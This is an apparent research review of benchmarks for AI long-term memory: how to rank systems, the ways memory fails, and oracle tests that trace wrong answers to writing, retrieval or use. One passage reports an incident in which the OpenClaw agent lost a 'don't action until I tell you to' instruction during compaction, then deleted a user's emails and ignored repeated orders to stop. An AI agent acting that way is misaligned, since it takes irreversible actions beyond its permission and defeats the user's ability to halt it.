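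Another option is to rank systems by their worst category. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factuality. Its mean of 0.79 hides that much of what it writes is false. They argue that the minimum is the right summary when a failure in one area ruins the others, since fluent writing does not make up for false claims.

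HELM Lite is a public leaderboard from Stanford that covers 54 models and ten kinds of test, none of them about long-term memory. Ranking its models by weakest result instead of mean score replaced all five top models and moved one model 21 places. The two rankings still agreed broadly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). So two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about the top, which is the part a buyer looks at.

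Ranking by the worst category also has problems. On HELM Lite, models consistently did worst on a test where all of them score low, such as translation, which is graded by strict word matching. Ranking by the minimum is then close to ranking by that one test. On MemoryArena, every memory system in the main comparison would tie, because they all score 0.00 on travel. The minimum is also sensitive to noise, since a small category is more likely to have an unusually low score by chance.

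Ranking systems by their lowest category score can also favor one that is mediocre throughout. In *MemSIF*'s LoCoMo test with Qwen3-8B, MemGAS had the lowest overall score of the eleven memory systems, 51.0%. But its category scores all lay between 49% and 54%, and its lowest was the second highest of any system's. Few users would pick it over GAM, which scored 71.7% overall and whose lowest category score was only one point below MemGAS's.

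Gilda and Gilda propose a scale that puts more or less weight on a system's lowest scores, with the minimum at one end, the ordinary mean in the middle and the maximum at the other end. They don't insist on the minimum, but they do want anyone who publishes a score to state the setting. For LongMemEval, the case for using the minimum depends on what the system is for. Its question types mostly test separate skills, so a system that recalls doses badly may still recall restaurants well. But if people also rely on it for doses, its skill with restaurants doesn't make up for giving someone the wrong dose.

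No single summary would have revealed Letta's strength in the earlier LongMemEval comparison:

| Summary | MemStrata (older version) | Letta |
|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Macro average | 84.9% | 81.7% |
| Worst category | 66.7% (preference) | 65.4% (multi-session) |
| Preference questions | 66.7% | 86.7% |

MemStrata scores highest on all three summaries but trails by 20 points in the category. Only the full profile of category scores shows this. The profile is most useful when it gives the number of questions behind each score, because readers can then reweight the categories and see which gaps are too small to trust. *MemEye* treats results in its smallest categories as hints about where a system goes wrong, not as proof of a difference. Zhu and colleagues, who score failure mechanisms separately on AgingBench, also report changes of ranking.

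### When an average is safe

An average can't mislead about the order of two systems if one scores at least as high as the other in every category. In the MemoryArena table, embedding search beats MemoRAG in search, maths and physics and ties with it in the other two categories, so no weighting can put MemoRAG first. Nor can any weighting put Letta, ReasoningBank or the graph version of Mem0 ahead of embedding search. A buyer can rule out these systems before choosing weights, provided the margins are larger than chance would explain. MemoRAG trails by only 0.01 in both search and maths.

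Whether one system leads in every category may also depend on the model. With Qwen3-8B, MemSIF outscored all ten other systems in every LoCoMo category. With the stronger DeepSeek-v4-pro, it still had the best total but was 2.18 points behind LightMem on multi-hop questions and 0.82 behind GAM on temporal ones.

An average is also safe if its weights match what the system will do. A company could sort a few hundred past requests into categories, use each category's share as its weight, and then raise the weights of categories where mistakes are serious. For a pharmacy's assistant, questions about changed doses might be 10% of requests but deserve half the total weight. The categories also have to resemble the real requests. A benchmark question about where someone went on their last family trip may be a poor guide to whether a system will notice that a prescription has changed.

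## In what distinct ways does long-term memory fail?

Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench around four mechanisms by which long-term memory can fail. Errors can arise when a system condenses its notes (compression), when similar facts compete (interference), when a fact changes (revision) or when someone alters the system itself (maintenance). All four can produce the same wrong answer, so a benchmark category such as "knowledge update" doesn't reveal the cause. Other researchers classify the failures differently, and they disagree most about how to classify cases where a model reads both an old and a new value and picks the old one.

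### The four mechanisms

| Mechanism | Example | Why it happens | What AgingBench counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | "10 mg" becomes "a daily medication" | Notes are shorter than the conversations behind them | Facts missing from memory at the end |
| Interference | The assistant mixes up John Smith and John Smyth | Similar entries pile up | Drop in accuracy on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The assistant treats a cancelled premium plan as active | A fact changed and the system didn't carry the change through | Changed facts answered with another version |
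| Maintenance | A regular Tuesday appointment disappears after an upgrade | An operation on the system altered the store | Extra facts lost compared with a run without the operation |

Compression and interference failures get worse as the history grows. Revision and maintenance failures happen after a specific event, such as a change in the user's life or an update to the software.

A missing fact looks the same whatever removed it, so AgingBench runs each history twice to isolate maintenance failures. In one run, a different internal model takes over the memory store at session 30 and does all later writing and reorganising. In the other, the original model continues. If the first run ended with 65% of the early facts and the second with 80%, the replacement would account for the 15-point difference, and ordinary compression for the remaining losses.

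### Choosing what to keep before anyone asks

Compression failures happen because a system has to guess what will matter before it sees the question. Details mentioned only once, such as names and amounts, tend to be lost first, while the general topic is usually kept.

Better instructions help only up to a point. In one of AgingBench's memory designs, a model rewrites a summary after each session. The prompt tells it to preserve every number, date and named person word for word, but also limits the summary to about 2% of the length of the history, or 2,000 words for a 100,000-word history. Eventually the model can't fit all those details within the limit.

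In one test history, a user says in session 4 that they are loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence and never mentions it again. GPT-6-luna kept the brand in its summary until session 30. As the summary grew, the line mentioning the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. Between sessions 31 and 35, every rewrite was too long and the software cut off the end, so the model could no longer name the brand.

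### An agent that lost its instructions

In February 2026, a similar loss apparently led an AI agent to delete emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

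Yue's real inbox was much larger. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she explained that its size had triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its history to fit the context window. The agent lost her instruction during compaction and started deleting emails. She told it to stop three times in about two minutes, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

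Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune says the agent deleted her entire inbox, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says it tried to delete emails.

The explanation comes from Yue, and the public accounts don't include the condensed history that could confirm it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were new. This was one long task, so the agent didn't have to carry anything between sessions. But long-term memory systems use the same condensing step, and the incident closely resembles Du's thought experiment about a coding agent that loses a safety instruction after three summaries. Yue's trial runs couldn't have revealed the problem if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

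### When similar facts compete

Interference can occur even when the system has lost nothing and no fact has changed. In one AgingBench history, the user gives their library membership number, 46912, in an early session. Over the next 195 sessions, they mention twelve other people's numbers, including an uncle's and a cousin's. A search for "library membership number" matches all thirteen. If it returns only the top ten, the user's number may not be among them. Even if it is, the model still has to work out which number belongs to the user.

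One mechanism can also lead to another, as when a blurred detail causes an interference failure. In a different AgingBench run, GPT-4o-mini kept a notebook about the VelvetEssence user and recorded the brand as the user's "preferred store". Later the user mentioned that a neighbour was hooked on MoonAura cosmetics, which left MoonAura as the only brand in the notebook with the word "cosmetics" beside it. From session 12 to session 20, the model gave MoonAura as the user's favourite cosmetics brand, although VelvetEssence was still in its notes.

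After session 24, one update deleted 86 notes, including the one about VelvetEssence. By session 50, the model named LushLuxe, a college roommate's favourite. A test that checked only the answers would have recorded a wrong brand at both points but would not have shown that the cause had changed.

### Old values against new ones

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested how models handle changing values without a memory system. Each model read a list that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories. The category "visual art", for example, might start as impressionism and later become baroque. With 300 values per category, the list had 13,800 assignments. The model then had to give either the first or the latest value for each category.

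With three values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94% both when asked for the first value and when asked for the latest. With 300, they recalled 24.6% of the first values and 3% of the latest. Of the errors on the latest value, 56.1% were earlier values from the same category, and very few were invented values.

Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size explained only 6% of the variation in how well they recalled the latest ones. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy across list lengths into a score with a maximum of about 188. The reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for the latest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. Every model did worse on the latest values, but the gap was small for Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models may not share the weakness. Most users won't change their dose 300 times, but a log of blood-pressure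 readings could easily get that long.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied when a model acts on an outdated memory. They had four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, choose among three actions, such as which meeting room to book. The table shows how often the models chose the action based on the outdated memory.

| Model size | Only the old value in memory | Old and new values in memory | Old note, current calendar entry | Same, with the old note made to look current |
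|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 92% | 50% | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7B | 99% | 50% | 0% | 72% |
| 4B | 100% | 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first column shows little because nothing in those prompts suggests that the value has changed. The last column is more worrying. The larger models ignored a plain outdated note, but followed it almost every time when a false date made it look even one day newer than the calendar entry. They read dates more accurately than the small models, so false dates influenced them more.

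A memory system could cause this problem itself by stamping each note with the date of its last rewrite, because an old dose in a freshly reorganised note would then look newer than the doctor's change. Hu and Ramachandran got near-perfect accuracy at all four sizes by resolving the conflict before giving the memory to the model. Their models were small and their prompts artificial, so the percentages may not apply to commercial assistants.

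### Running totals and other derived values

Some answers never appear in a conversation and have to be worked out from a series of updates. Suppose a user sets a food budget of $400, spends $60, gets a $15 refund and spends another $45. The balance is $310. In general, if the starting value is $v_0$ and the changes are $d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_t$, the current value is

$$v_t = v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i.$$

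If the system misses the $15 refund, it reports a balance of $295 instead of $310. Every later balance will also be $15 too low, even if it records everything else correctly. Another missed entry would add its own error or partly cancel the first. Questions about individual purchases could easily fail to reveal the problem, since the system may recall the other purchases perfectly.

Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of derived value by asking GPT-6-luna about facts that had changed 6 to 30 times over 200 sessions, such as the user's coworking space. The model had to give the current value, the previous value and the number of values so far.

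| Number of values | RAG: current | RAG: previous | RAG: count | Full history: current | Full history: previous | Full history: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 93% | 69% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 82% | 46% | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 21% | 0% | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 8% | 0% | 83% | 64% | 6% |

RAG failed once there were more values than one search returned. Even with the full history in its context, the model could hardly ever count 30 updates, so a larger context window wouldn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing derived values explicitly or recomputing them periodically. Recomputing can also correct earlier mistakes if the system has kept the original updates.

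### Why the type of question doesn't reveal the cause

Suppose the assistant in the medication example answers "10 mg" in September. LongMemEval would classify this as a failed knowledge-update question, but the failure could have happened in four ways:

| What happened | What the model read in September | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The system never stored the new dose | 10 mg | Compression |
| It stored both doses, but the search returned only the old one | 10 mg | Interference |
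| The search returned both, and the model chose the old one | 10 mg and 20 mg | Revision |
| A new internal model deleted the note about the change | 10 mg | Maintenance |

Each cause needs a different repair. Better search, for instance, won't recover a dose that the system never stored.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a question's type is a poor guide to why a model fails it. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed for 306 LongMemEval questions, and it got 36 wrong. Judge models from two families agreed that 16 of these errors were cases of "state drift", in which the model had the current information but acted on an outdated or incomplete version. Drift accounted for 10 of the 14 failed multi-session questions but only 2 of the 8 failed knowledge-update questions. These counts are small, and human annotators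 found less drift than the judge models did.

AgingBench counts any reply that gives another version of a changed fact as a revision failure. Such replies would also occur if the system had never stored the latest version, so the count doesn't establish the cause either. Zhu and colleagues use oracle tests to separate these cases.

### Sorting failures by the step that went wrong

*MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) classifies failures by the step that caused them. In a summary failure, the system drops an important detail, so that "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". In a storage failure, it doesn't update the store properly, for example by keeping "Dan likes pizza" after Dan has come to hate pizza, or by rejecting "Dan likes burgers" as a contradiction. In a retrieval failure, the search misses the relevant entry or returns misleading ones. In a reasoning failure,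 the answering model has the right memories but still answers incorrectly.

MemFail has five datasets with 692 questions in total, each dataset targeting a particular weakness. One gives a rule with a condition and tests whether the memory system retains the condition. In another, the user mentions several favourite hats in separate conversations and then asks which ones to pack. GPT-5-mini answers every question, so differences in scores come from the memory systems. A judge model receives everything in the store and everything the search returned, and attributes each error to a step in the memory process. It matched human labels 98.4% of the time in a check on 100 examples.

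No system did best on every task. StructMem, which stores a graph of linked facts, did well on conditions and on chains of related facts but very badly on lists of preferences. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Most failures came from summarising or retrieval, though Mem0 often failed to store all the details of long profiles. Garg and colleagues also tested a system that stores conversations word for word, which rules out summary and storage failures. It did best on conditions and worst on questions that needed several scattered entries.

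The steps are harder to tell apart than these labels suggest. In one example, a man builds clockwork toys only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, and the store lost the threshold. Garg and colleagues call this a summary failure. In another, a character called Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, and the store lost the "only". They call this a storage failure, although the loss is of the same kind. Whenever the judge and the humans disagreed, one chose storage and the other summary, or one chose summary and the other retrieval.

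### Sorting failures by the reader's shortcut

Fan and colleagues tried to work out from finished answers what had caused state drift. Their judges could agree on whether drift had occurred but hardly ever on why, so the team built StateMemBench, which sets the cause in advance.

Each scenario starts as a short program of events, such as setting a value, adding a rule or withdrawing a decision. Replaying the program gives the correct answer. Fan and colleagues also wrote simple shortcuts that a careless reader might use, such as trusting the most frequently mentioned value. They kept scenarios in which a shortcut gives a different answer from the full replay. The shortcuts define five failure modes:

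| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Status | A value changed, but the answer sticks to an earlier, more prominent one |
| Salience | Nothing changed, but a value mentioned more often beats the right one |
| Sequence | An input changed, but the system doesn't recompute a figure that depends on it |
| Compound | Several of these happen together |
| Anti-trap | The original answer still holds, but the system discards it too readily |

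StateMemBench has 322 questions across 234 scenarios and records whether a wrong answer is the one the shortcut predicts. Given the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% correctly and gave the shortcut's answer on 64.0%. With StateMem, a system Fan and colleagues designed to track which facts are current, the same model answered 36.3% correctly and gave the shortcut's answer on 49.1%. Mem0 answered 17.7% correctly.

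These scores are low partly because every scenario contains a trap and the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the scores don't show how often an assistant would give outdated answers in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that StateMem's design mirrors the shortcuts behind the traps, so its lead is an upper bound.

StateMem could also flag too much old information as doubtful. When a fact changes, it marks everything that depended on that fact for rechecking. This helped with sequence errors but lowered its score by 12.5 points on the anti-trap questions in long conversations, where the original answer was still right.

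### Sorting failures by what the user asked for

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks by what should happen to a memory. The model may need to remember a fact, forget one, update one, or reflect (draw a conclusion from several clues). A fifth category, trajectories, mixes these operations over time. The benchmark has 403 conversations and 2,006 questions. Some questions ask for the current value of a fact, and others ask which remark changed it or what it was before. The testers ask each question twice, once straight after the evidence and once with the evidence scattered through about 61,000 tokens of other chat.

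The table gives accuracy with scattered evidence. GPT-4.1-mini answers in the first three rows.

| Set-up | Remember | Forget | Update | Reflect | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 83.8% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 72.7% |
| Search over single turns | 75.7% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 68.3% | 44.4% |
| Search over whole sessions | 89.7% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 78.5% |
| Mem0 | 64.5% | 58.0% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 42.4% |
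| MemOS | 86.0% | 77.0% | 80.2% | 76.9% | 72.9% |

Searching whole sessions instead of single turns raised the update score by 30 points with the same answering model. A remark like "make that 20 instead" means little without the turns around it. Most of the update questions that the turn-level search failed were therefore retrieval problems. (Several of the authors work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS.)

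Hao and colleagues argue that a correct answer can rest on a wrong memory. For example, a user might ask an assistant to delete a temporary password but keep a related fact. With the evidence right before the question, GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.9% of all questions correctly, but in 26.5% of the relevant tests it revealed values it was supposed to forget. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.8% correctly and revealed such values in only 11.3% of those tests. The judge grades the replies, so it would miss a password that stays in the store but never appears in an answer.

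### Where the classifications disagree

Applied to two versions of the medication error, the four benchmarks give different diagnoses:

| Benchmark | The system never stored 20 mg, and the reply is "10 mg" | The model read both doses, and the reply is "10 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| AgingBench | Counts as revision, although the write stage lost the fact | Revision |
| MemFail | Storage failure | Reasoning failure |
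| StateMemBench | Counts as an outdated answer | State drift |
| MemOps | Failed update | Failed update |

Garg and colleagues say that reasoning failures aren't failures of the memory system, and they found few of them. Fan and colleagues treat these failures as the central problem, and they were the largest group in their LongMemEval test. The results are compatible because none of MemFail's five datasets contains a fact that changes. Its answering model rarely had to choose between an old value and a new one, so its low rate of reasoning failures is weak evidence about changed doses. It also seems wrong to blame only the answering model, because Hu and Ramachandran's models did much better when something else had settled the conflict first, and a memory system could do that.

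The researchers also define "interference" differently. Chattaraj and Raj use it for cases where an old value prevents a model from recalling the new one, which is a revision failure in AgingBench. Zhu and colleagues reserve it for competition between facts that haven't changed, such as the library numbers. A model that does badly on Chattaraj and Raj's test may therefore do well on AgingBench's interference measure.

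AgingBench also has no separate category for updating too eagerly. If a system deletes "Dan likes pizza" after learning that Dan also likes burgers, AgingBench would count the missing fact as compression. MemFail tests for this mistake with its lists of preferences, and StateMemBench with its anti-trap questions. A developer who saw only the compression score might respond by allowing longer notes, which wouldn't stop the system from deleting facts that are still true.

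## How can a wrong answer be traced to its cause?

If an oracle test turns a wrong answer into a right one, the stage it replaced caused the error. Zhu and colleagues run each AgingBench question three times in this way to divide a system's errors into retrieval, write and use errors. Other researchers leave the system unchanged and inspect each stage. The two approaches can trace the same wrong answer to different stages.

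### Three runs of the same question

P1 is the system as it is. It searches its own store, and the answering model replies.

P2 keeps the store but replaces the search. Whatever the model searches for, it receives every entry in the store that contains the correct value or a competing one. For a question about the user's current dose, the competing values are the earlier doses. For a question about the library membership number, they are the numbers of the uncle, the cousin and the others. P2 can't repair the store, so a dose the system never wrote down is still missing.

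P3 also replaces the store. The model receives the remarks from the original conversations that state the correct and competing values, unaltered by summary or search.

In P2 and P3, the tester doesn't mark which value is correct. The material also arrives through the system's usual channel, so a model that normally searches still searches. If Acc is the share of questions answered correctly in a run, then

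$$\text{use error} = 1 - \text{Acc}(P3),$$

$$\text{write error} = \text{Acc}(P3) - \text{Acc}(P2),$$

$$\text{retrieval error} = \text{Acc}(P2) - \text{Acc}(P1).$$

Retrieval errors disappear when the model is given the right notes. Write errors disappear when it is given the original conversation instead of the system's notes. Use errors remain even when it is given the evidence. The rates of these three types add up to the system's total error rate, 1 − Acc(P1).

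The MemoryArena test that gave agents the correct earlier results resembles P3. But those agents already had the full history in their prompts, so there was no memory system to diagnose.

### Two systems with the same score

Two invented systems each answer 55 of 100 questions correctly:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| P1, as it is | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P2, perfect search | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| P3, original evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
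| Retrieval error | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Write error | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Use error | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a perfect search, system B would get 88 questions right. Its store holds nearly everything it needs, so its developers should work on the search, perhaps by adding keyword matching. A perfect search would take system A only to 70. To improve it further, its developers have to change what it stores, for example by keeping the original remarks alongside the summaries. Even with perfect memory, each system would still get ten questions wrong.

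### Six systems, one wrong answer

In one AgingBench history, the user's budget app is PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentions that Alex's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems which bank the user's app works with, and six answered StarlingBank.

Three of the six (plain passage retrieval, LightMem and MemoryOS) gave the right answer in P2, so their fault was in retrieval. The other three answered correctly only when given the original remarks. Mem0 had stored the names of both apps, but no entry linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. Another entry began "It integrates with" and named StarlingBank, but didn't identify "it". Two systems that rewrite summaries had lost ZephyrBank. The seventh system, which answered correctly, had recorded both apps and their owners in a notebook.

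Plain passage retrieval found the remark about ZephyrBank but missed the remarks that identified StarlingBank as the partner of Alex's app. A tester who checked only whether the results contained the right answer would blame the answering model. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a similar rule, counting an error as a utilization failure if the search returned at least one relevant entry. A developer following that rule might pay for a stronger model when the system needed a better search.

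### Systems with no search, and maintenance failures

Some systems put their whole memory into the prompt, so there is no search for P2 to replace. Zhu and colleagues run only P1 and P3 on these systems, then check the memory text for each question that P3 repairs. They count a write error if the correct value is absent and a retrieval error if it is present. The retrieval label is debatable, because many people would call it a use failure when a model overlooks something already in its prompt.

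The three runs also can't identify maintenance failures, which look like write errors. For these, AgingBench relies on its paired runs, one with the internal model replaced and one without. Let $K$ be the number of tested facts in memory after session 8, by which time the user has stated all of them. Let $K_{\text{same}}$ and $K_{\text{new}}$ be the numbers of these facts still in memory at session 50, without and with the replacement. Then

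$$\text{maintenance loss} = \frac{K_{\text{same}} - K_{\text{new}}}{K}.$$

Facts that the system never stored don't count against the new internal model, and the answering model stays the same in both runs. The loss is negative if the new internal model keeps more facts than the old one would have. The test only checks whether the correct value still appears somewhere in memory, so a new model that kept "ZephyrBank" but no longer linked it to the user's app would show no loss.

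### How the split depends on the order

The runs repair the search first and the store second. Reversing the order can change the result. Suppose that in 15 of system A's 20 write errors, the system stored the fact imprecisely and the search would have missed it even if it had been stored accurately. The other five need only more accurate storage.

| Order of repair | Gain from better search | Gain from better writing |
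|---|---|---|
| Search first, as in AgingBench | 15 questions | 20 questions |
| Writing first | 30 questions | 5 questions |

Writing appears to be the main problem under the first order, and retrieval under the second. Both results are correct, because 15 questions need both repairs. The write error of 0.20 therefore overstates the benefit of improving the notes alone, which would fix only five questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their runs form a ladder and don't cover every combination. A fourth run, with a perfect store and the system's own search, would reveal the overlap.

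### What counts as a perfect search?

In AgingBench, a perfect search also returns competing values. In the medication example, it would return both the 10 mg and the 20 mg entries, so a model that wrongly chose 10 mg would have made a use error. If a perfect search returned only the current dose, the same mistake would count as a retrieval error. To measure the effect of competing values, Zhu and colleagues add a run called P3gold, which supplies only the remarks with the correct value. The difference between Acc(P3gold) and Acc(P3) is the share of questions the model gets wrong because it confuses the answer with its competitors.

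P3 also gives the model an unusually tidy prompt. In another run, P3ctx, the tester mixes the same evidence into whatever the model was reading in P1. The table shows GPT-6-luna's use error after 50 sessions:

| Memory system | Evidence alone | Evidence in the usual context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain passage retrieval | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Self-managed notebook | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| LightMem | 0.02 | 0.12 |
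| Summary rewritten each session | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Mem0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

When the evidence appeared among Mem0's usual search results, the model failed ten times as often. The standard use error is therefore a lower bound. Some errors attributed to retrieval or writing in the main runs may happen because the model is misled by notes such as the StarlingBank entry.

Use errors can be divided further. *Know It, Act on It* examined 722 cases in which Mem0 passed a direct test of a user's preference but failed to act on it. One rerun supplied the part of the conversation containing the preference, and another stated the preference outright, as in "This user has a pollen allergy". If only the second rerun succeeded, the model had failed to recognize the preference in the conversation. If neither did, it had failed to apply a preference it had been told about.

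Zhu and colleagues describe their results as a diagnosis that points to a candidate stage, and they don't claim to find a unique cause. As one check, they use plain passage retrieval, which stores the raw conversation. Its write error should therefore be zero, and any other result would mean the test was faulty. The method also relies on a perfect substitute never making answers worse, but it could do so if, for example, the ordinary search returned only the right dose and the perfect one added the old dose. As a second check, Zhu and colleagues report any clearly negative error as an anomaly rather than a measurement.

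### EvalMem's inspection of each stage

*EvalMem* (2026) lets the memory system answer normally and then has three judge models examine what happened. One checks whether the store holds the necessary fact. Another checks whether the search returned it. The last gives the answering model the original evidence and checks its new answer, much as P3 does. The judges assign eleven kinds of defect:

| Stage | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
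|---|---|---|
| Write | Fact missing, ambiguous or wrong | Store contains an unsupported "fact" |
| Retrieval | Fact stored but not found, ranked below fifth place, or buried in irrelevant text | Search returns a misleading entry |
| Use | Model ignores the evidence or reasons badly from it | Model makes up an answer |

One wrong answer can have several defects. But if the store lacks a usable version of the fact, *EvalMem* counts a writing defect and not a retrieval defect, because no search could have found the fact. AgingBench also attributes such errors to writing.

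The table shows average results for seven memory systems, each using GPT-4o-mini both internally and to answer the questions. DynaMem-Bench is EvalMem's own benchmark of 962 questions, in which each system talks to a simulated user whose circumstances change and sometimes change back.

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Write defects | Retrieval defects | Use defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 68.1% | 7.7% | 22.1% | 6.5% |
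| LongMemEval-S | 73.4% | 8.5% | 18.3% | 5.4% |
| DynaMem-Bench | 60.8% | 9.7% | 25.9% | 5.0% |

The defect rates are shares of all questions, although only wrong answers can have defects. On LoCoMo, the three rates add up to 36.3%, more than the 31.9% of questions answered wrongly, because a wrong answer can have more than one defect. Retrieval defects were the most common on all three benchmarks. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini, use defects on LoCoMo fell by 29%, but retrieval defects fell by only 9%.

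*EvalMem* tested the diagnosis by adding a more searchable index built from each system's existing memories. On LoCoMo, average accuracy rose by 2.5 points and retrieval defects fell by 3.2 points. GAM and MemBox, which had high rates of retrieval defects, gained more than four points each, while TiMem, which had the lowest rate, gained 0.3. This supports the diagnosis, although the index removed only about a seventh of the retrieval defects.

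### Questions with no answer

Many LoCoMo scores leave out the adversarial questions, but *EvalMem* includes all 446 of them. For these questions, the memory store should contain no matching fact. An ideal system has stored nothing false on the subject, retrieves nothing misleading, and answers that it has no information.

A false entry in the memory store might come from careless summarizing, for example when "grandma" becomes "grandparents". If the search returns that entry, *EvalMem* counts a write defect, because the entry shouldn't have existed. If the store has no false entries but the search returns something misleading, *EvalMem* counts a retrieval defect.

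Misleading search results caused defects in 2.0% of all LoCoMo questions. Only questions with no answer can have this defect, and it affected about 9% of those. On DynaMem-Bench, where outdated facts can also mislead, the equivalent share is about 20%.

### How reliable are EvalMem's judgments?

A judge that fails to find a stored fact will wrongly report a write defect. In *EvalMem*, searching with only the question missed 29.8% of the facts known to be in the store. Searching with the known evidence as well, from several angles, reduced this to 4.4%. But these rates come from a store of raw LoCoMo conversation, and facts in a condensed store may be harder to recognize.

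Human annotators checked 450 of the judges' decisions and agreed with 94.4% of them, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The process uses an average of 8.5 model calls and 47,200 input tokens per question.

The exact rates are uncertain, even though they are reported to one decimal place. In the main results for LoCoMo, the search failed to return a stored fact in 12.0% of all questions. In a separate experiment with the same number of search results, it failed in 5.0% of the questions that have an answer. Leaving out the questions without an answer should have raised the rate. Retrieval defects are still the most common kind with either figure.

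A diagnosis also depends on the benchmark's answer key being correct. *EvalMem* illustrates its method with a LoCoMo question that asks what Melanie's hand-painted bowl reminds her of. The reference answer is "art and self-expression". MemBox replied that the meaning wasn't specified, and the judges reported a retrieval defect because MemBox's search had missed the relevant remark. But in that remark Caroline is talking about her own bowl, so the question names the wrong person and MemBox's reply was arguably right.

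### Marking the evidence in advance

*WorldMemArena* is built so that wrong answers can be diagnosed. Each session contains about ten labeled facts to remember, three updates and two distractors, and each question lists the facts needed to answer it. Judges score each stage against these labels.

Some systems that stored most of the marked facts still answered badly. All the systems in the table use GPT-5.4-nano.

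| System | Marked facts stored | Evidence retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 85.2% | 85.0% | 57.8% |
| A-Mem | 52.5% | 74.2% | 54.6% |
| M2A | 86.8% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| AUGUSTUS | 84.6% | 57.3% | 42.0% |

A-Mem stored far fewer of the facts than M2A but answered more questions correctly. Its search returned more of the evidence needed to answer the questions, which fits the idea that retrieval often limits accuracy.

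For each changed fact, the maintenance score gives one point if only the new version remains, half a point if both versions remain, and none if only the old one does. A system that recorded every change and never deleted anything would score 50%. The ten systems tested scored only slightly higher, between 52.7% and 59.0%.

Marked evidence shows which stage performed badly, but not whether fixing that stage would have corrected the answer. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this by replacing each stage's output in a small model's memory system for text and images. It traced 394 of 467 wrong answers to a stage. Retrieval accounted for 34% of those, writing for 18%, updating for 10%, and answering for 38%. The paper couldn't assign the other 73 errors to any stage.

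All these methods need a known answer, and most need access to the memory store. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory for agents that handle images as well as text, notes that few benchmarks expose every stage. If a commercial assistant hides its store, a tester can still supply the original evidence and measure errors in using it, but can't tell writing errors from retrieval errors.

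## What did AgingBench find when it scored each failure mechanism separately?

The two versions of AgingBench support different conclusions. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues compared 14 models and concluded that none was best on every failure mechanism. On 10 November 2026 they published a rebuilt benchmark that compares ten memory systems. The best system still depended on the mechanism, but much less among the strongest systems.

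### Seven jobs for an assistant

In the first version, a program generated the test material. It put facts into a series of sessions and recorded which facts replaced others, which resembled each other, and which answers depended on several facts. Because every correct answer was known in advance, the testers could score by rule, checking whether the reply or the stored notes contained the expected name or number.

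| Scenario | What the agent has to remember |
|---|---|
| Research literature | Figures from technical reports |
| Personal assistant | Budgets, allergies and scheduling rules, some of which change |
| Project knowledge base | Decisions from meetings |
| Software engineering | Design notes, some later withdrawn |
| Notebook | Personal facts, in files the agent organises itself |
| Mixed assistant | Facts on many subjects, with corrections and maintenance |
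| Coding project | The design of a program that changes over time |

In the project scenario, the team sets a target of 85% test coverage in session 6 and reports reaching 87% in session 11. An agent that answers 87% when asked for the target has confused two facts that are both still in its memory.

In most scenarios, the test software had a model rewrite a summary after each session, and the agent saw only that summary. In the notebook and coding scenarios, the agent kept its own files. The coding scenario ran on two coding agents, OpenHands and Anthropic's Claude Code.

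### Which model came first depended on the measure

The table shows three of the eight models, all of which worked with the same short instructions for writing summaries. The half-life is the number of sessions before a score falls to half its starting value, and the running-total error is the difference between the agent's total and the true total.

| Model | Research: half-life | Project: decisions kept | Mixed assistant: earlier facts recalled | Personal assistant: running-total error |
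|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 132 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.9 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 227 |

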